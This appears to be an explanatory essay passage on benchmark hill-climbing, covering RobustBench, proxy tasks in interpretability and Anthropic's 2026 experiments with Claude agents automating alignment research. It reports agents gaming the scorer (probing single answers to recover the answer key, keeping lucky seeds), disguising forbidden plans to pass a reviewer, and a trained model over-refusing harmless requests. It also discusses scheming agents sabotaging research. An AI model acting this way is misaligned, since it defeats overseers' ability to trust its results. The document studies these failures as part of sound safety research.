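Progress has been slow. The top score was 65.88% in October 2020 and 66.58% the following March. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it from 71% to about 74%, using 300 million artificial training images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found 98 models in this category, none from after 2024, with a best score of 75.28%. The share of images on which the leading network was wrong or could be fooled therefore fell by a little over a quarter in about four years, whereas ImageNet's winning error rate fell by more than three quarters between 2012 and 2015.

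Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust network gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Bunzel complains that papers rarely report this comparison, which a company would need to decide whether the protection is worth having.

A perfect score is probably out of reach. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. In their small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered images. The small changes had made roughly a tenth of the images stop looking like what their labels said, so the answer key was wrong for those images. The gap that researchers can hope to close is therefore nearer 15 points than 25. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000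 advanced chips.

RobustBench limits the adversary to small changes to the input, which gives it an agreed target and automatic scoring, and failures on the test do no harm. But its cases aren't representative, because a real adversary can ignore the limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe resistance to small changes as necessary for security but not sufficient in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They think the corresponding problem for language models is harder, because an adversary can type anything, people disagree about which outputs are harmful, and companies may change their models without announcing it.

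Here, a careful referee and a shared target made it much harder for researchers to mistake a broken test for a better defence, which was important because so many published defences had failed. They did not bring rapid progress, just as they had not in CASP's slow years.

### Proxy tasks

In late 2025 a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of neural networks made stand-ins part of its general method, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a meaningful goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test, and then a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on today's models. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break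 a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. It had mostly measured how accurately these tools reproduced the activity, but later decided that it had learned far more from trying to do something useful with them. Simpler methods did as well or better on several such tasks, so the team cut back its work on the tools. It also warns that researchers can fit a proxy too closely. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. The team therefore recommends repeatedly looking for ways that success on the proxy could fail to bring researchers closer to the goal, and replacing the proxy when that happens.

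## AI agents hill-climbing on alignment scores

In two 2026 experiments, researchers at Anthropic gave teams of AI agents alignment problems that a computer could score and let them hill-climb for days. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether the common task method works for alignment research. In both, the agents raised the scores substantially, and the researchers then checked how much of the gain carried over to other data and models.

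### Nine agents and a remote scorer

The April experiment used weak-to-strong supervision, the stand-in task in which a large model learns from a small model's imperfect labels. Wen and colleagues used two openly available Qwen models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They built three sets of two-choice questions. Each set had separate training examples for the two models, a test from the same source as the training data, and a second test that was harder or came from a different source.

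| Question | Training data and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Does this program work? | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the chat questions. Each had a sandbox, a closed-off computer where it could write code and train models, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR, the share of the performance gap that the method had recovered. The server resembles Donoho's scoring referee, except that the agents could submit as often as they liked.

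Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and the agents could start from the researchers' code. The agents also saw a score after every submission, so their choices were based partly on the test data, and some of the 0.97 is probably luck.

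### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75. It looks for the weak model's more trustworthy labels and trains the student only on those:

1. Run every training example through the strong model before any training, and record the numbers that the model computes internally. Similar examples get similar numbers.
2. Give an example a higher mark if a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, can predict its weak label from these numbers, and if its nearest neighbours have the same weak label.
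3. Raise the mark if the example has many close neighbours, and if the weak model was fairly sure of its label (about 89%) but not certain.
4. Keep the half of the examples with the highest marks, balanced between the two answers, and train the student on them.

Suppose the weak model labels one example "first reply" but labels nine of the ten most similar examples "second reply". The odd label is more likely to be a mistake, and the method will probably drop that example. The method can do this without correct answers because the strong model already represents similar examples in similar ways.

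### Trying the ideas elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the ideas to the mathematics and code questions. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice what the researchers' own tuning had achieved there. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That idea relies heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

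The test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, went worse, with a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In their fuller account, Wen and colleagues identify the tested method as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat questions, not the winning method, which scored 0.97. The tested method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from which answer the strong model itself favors, and corrects the doubtful labels. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic also describes the tested idea as the agents' most effective. If the fuller account is accurate, nobody has reported a production test of the winning method.

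Wen and colleagues think the corrections failed because Sonnet 4's base model showed only weak preferences between the replies. They had asked it for a one-letter answer and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, but they had not tried this.

### Attacks on the scorer

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, and had the student choose it without using the weak supervisor. For code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, since some models' programs were right more often.

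Agents also exploited the scorer directly. For each of the five questions they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction, submitted again and saw whether the PGR went up or down, which revealed the right answer. Five answers make little difference to a score, but with unlimited submissions an agent could recover the whole answer key this way. Agents also trained the same method repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next version.

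Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Some of the mathematics and code shortcuts also worked on the second tests, so testing on questions from a different source did not reveal them. For this reason, the agents hill-climbed only on the chat questions, which were harder to game, and Wen and colleagues recommend a final check on entirely new datasets.

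ImageNet's organisers could largely rely on competitors not to attack the test, but nobody can count on that with agents like these.

### Ten failures in small models

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader experiment. Each team of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents trained models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes on one chip.

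The rules closed some of April's loopholes. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the scored questions, so it could not extract answers one by one. Before training, the agent had to write a description of its method, which it could not change afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model.

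Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the headroom, the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one, the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score for n benchmarks was the geometric mean,

(closed₁ × closed₂ × … × closedₙ)^(1/n),

which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, so it ranks below a method that closes 50% on all three. If a method fails to improve on even one benchmark, it scores zero.

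The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom:

| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts what it otherwise denies | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
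| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

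A method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The evaluator rejected it only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose more than ten points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. The method with the best headline result, which was against reward hacking, also lowered its model's mathematics score by ten points. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, but changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

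### Did the models really behave better?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. It tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material, such as an unfamiliar set of text-adventure games for power seeking. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

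They had used the hidden benchmarks to select those methods, so the cleanest test was a separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations meant to provoke each failure, and also scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in both short and longer conversations.

But methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard did not always do better in the audit. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the scores in the same order were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, so the winner did no better than the mid-leaderboard method. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these two failures, which isn't enough to establish a pattern. The last gains on the leaderboard may have come mostly from fitting the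 benchmarks, or such small models may already have been about as safe as they could get.

The number of benchmarks made a large difference. A team that climbed on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of its headroom. The method also closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, but on two others that the team had not seen, it closed only 2.0% on one and made the model worse on the other. Anyone who checked only the hidden benchmark would have approved a method that failed two other tests of the same problem.

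Scores can also improve while a model becomes less helpful. Chen and colleagues ran agents for a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, using a combined score for ten kinds of harm. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but it refused so many harmless requests that it failed a check the researchers had set in advance. The best version that passed all the checks reached 21.6. Without the check on refusals, a laboratory would have chosen the less helpful model and recorded more than twice the progress.

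### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for training methods from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

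The contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from every score, while the researchers could not run or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but researchers might have fixed some of these ideas if they could have run the code even once. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agents may have won there mainly by refining the method through trial and error.

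The result still matters for a laboratory's budget. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130 at the paper's rate of $4 an hour per agent, excluding the chips used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

In another comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point, though they still relied on human research, since both groups began by surveying the published literature. The agents also tended to settle on whatever approach dominated that literature. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. Giving the agents different starting directions had greatly improved their results in April, but in August, giving five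 agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied without raising the final score.

### Cheating, and a test on a production model

A monitor later read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one excluded entry, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

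The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cheating, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

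That is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison is narrow. The audit that guided the agent's search also produced the final score, so this test lacked the independent check used for the small models. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the result covers only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

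### Designing something to climb

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers need data, models and metrics that agents can hill-climb on without overfitting. Both experiments support this, because ideas were easy to produce and most of the trouble came from scores that rewarded the wrong thing. DARPA's speech programme also spent its first two years repairing its tests, but its contractors submitted only a few entries a year, whereas agents probe the scorer continuously.

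The evidence suggests that agents should hill-climb on several dissimilar benchmarks and submit something they can't adjust answer by answer. It also suggests that researchers should check for the easiest ways to look safe, such as refusing more, and hold back at least one test that they never use to make choices. Even then, researchers can only guard against shortcuts they have thought of.

Hill-climbing also requires an existing evaluation. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Agents could then test far fewer ideas, and progress on alignment might fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

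Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. The company hopes that a method that worked across many fields could train agents to judge research that has no such measure. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on methods carrying over to new settings, and the second idea from April failed on computer code.

### Research that nobody can mark

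The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described the underlying difficulty a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In "conceptual research", they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement that way.

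Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people are good at judging normal science. Agents could then do a lot of work on better ways to evaluate the conceptual part. If the agents might be scheming (secretly working against their developers), he thinks evaluation has to be much stricter, because they could sabotage research or withhold their best ideas.

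In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if the agents are not scheming. Their main concern is that, after the experiments, someone has to judge what a set of scores implies about the next model. There is no answer key for that judgement, and people may get it wrong in consistent ways.

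Combining evidence from several studies is one source of error. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%. A reader who treats the studies as independent will be far too confident, even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

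Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in the agents' work to be harder to catch. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook. They may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as revealing a test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully.

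Carlsmith's plan relies on later experiments to expose mistakes in empirical work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will happen in time for alignment, since a mistaken assessment might first lead people to release a dangerous model. They also see a problem with the hope that agents will learn judgement from easier tasks, because nobody can confirm that the skill carries over to tasks people can't grade.

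The 2026 experiments settle the easiest part of this dispute by showing that agents can cheaply do alignment research that aims to raise a score, at least on small models and with some transfer to other data. The agents will also exploit a faulty score without being told to. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have, so the worry about research that people can't follow has not yet come true in this kind of work. But every method in these experiments had a score, and people decided what the scores meant, so the results provide little evidence about the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues fear most.

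Some of their proposed experiments would test those judgements more directly. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a real project that finished after the agent's training cutoff, ask it to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the project found. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, then count how many a second team catches with an agent's help. Both experiments would supply known answers for judgements that normally have none, though the finished projects can cover only questions that people have already answered.
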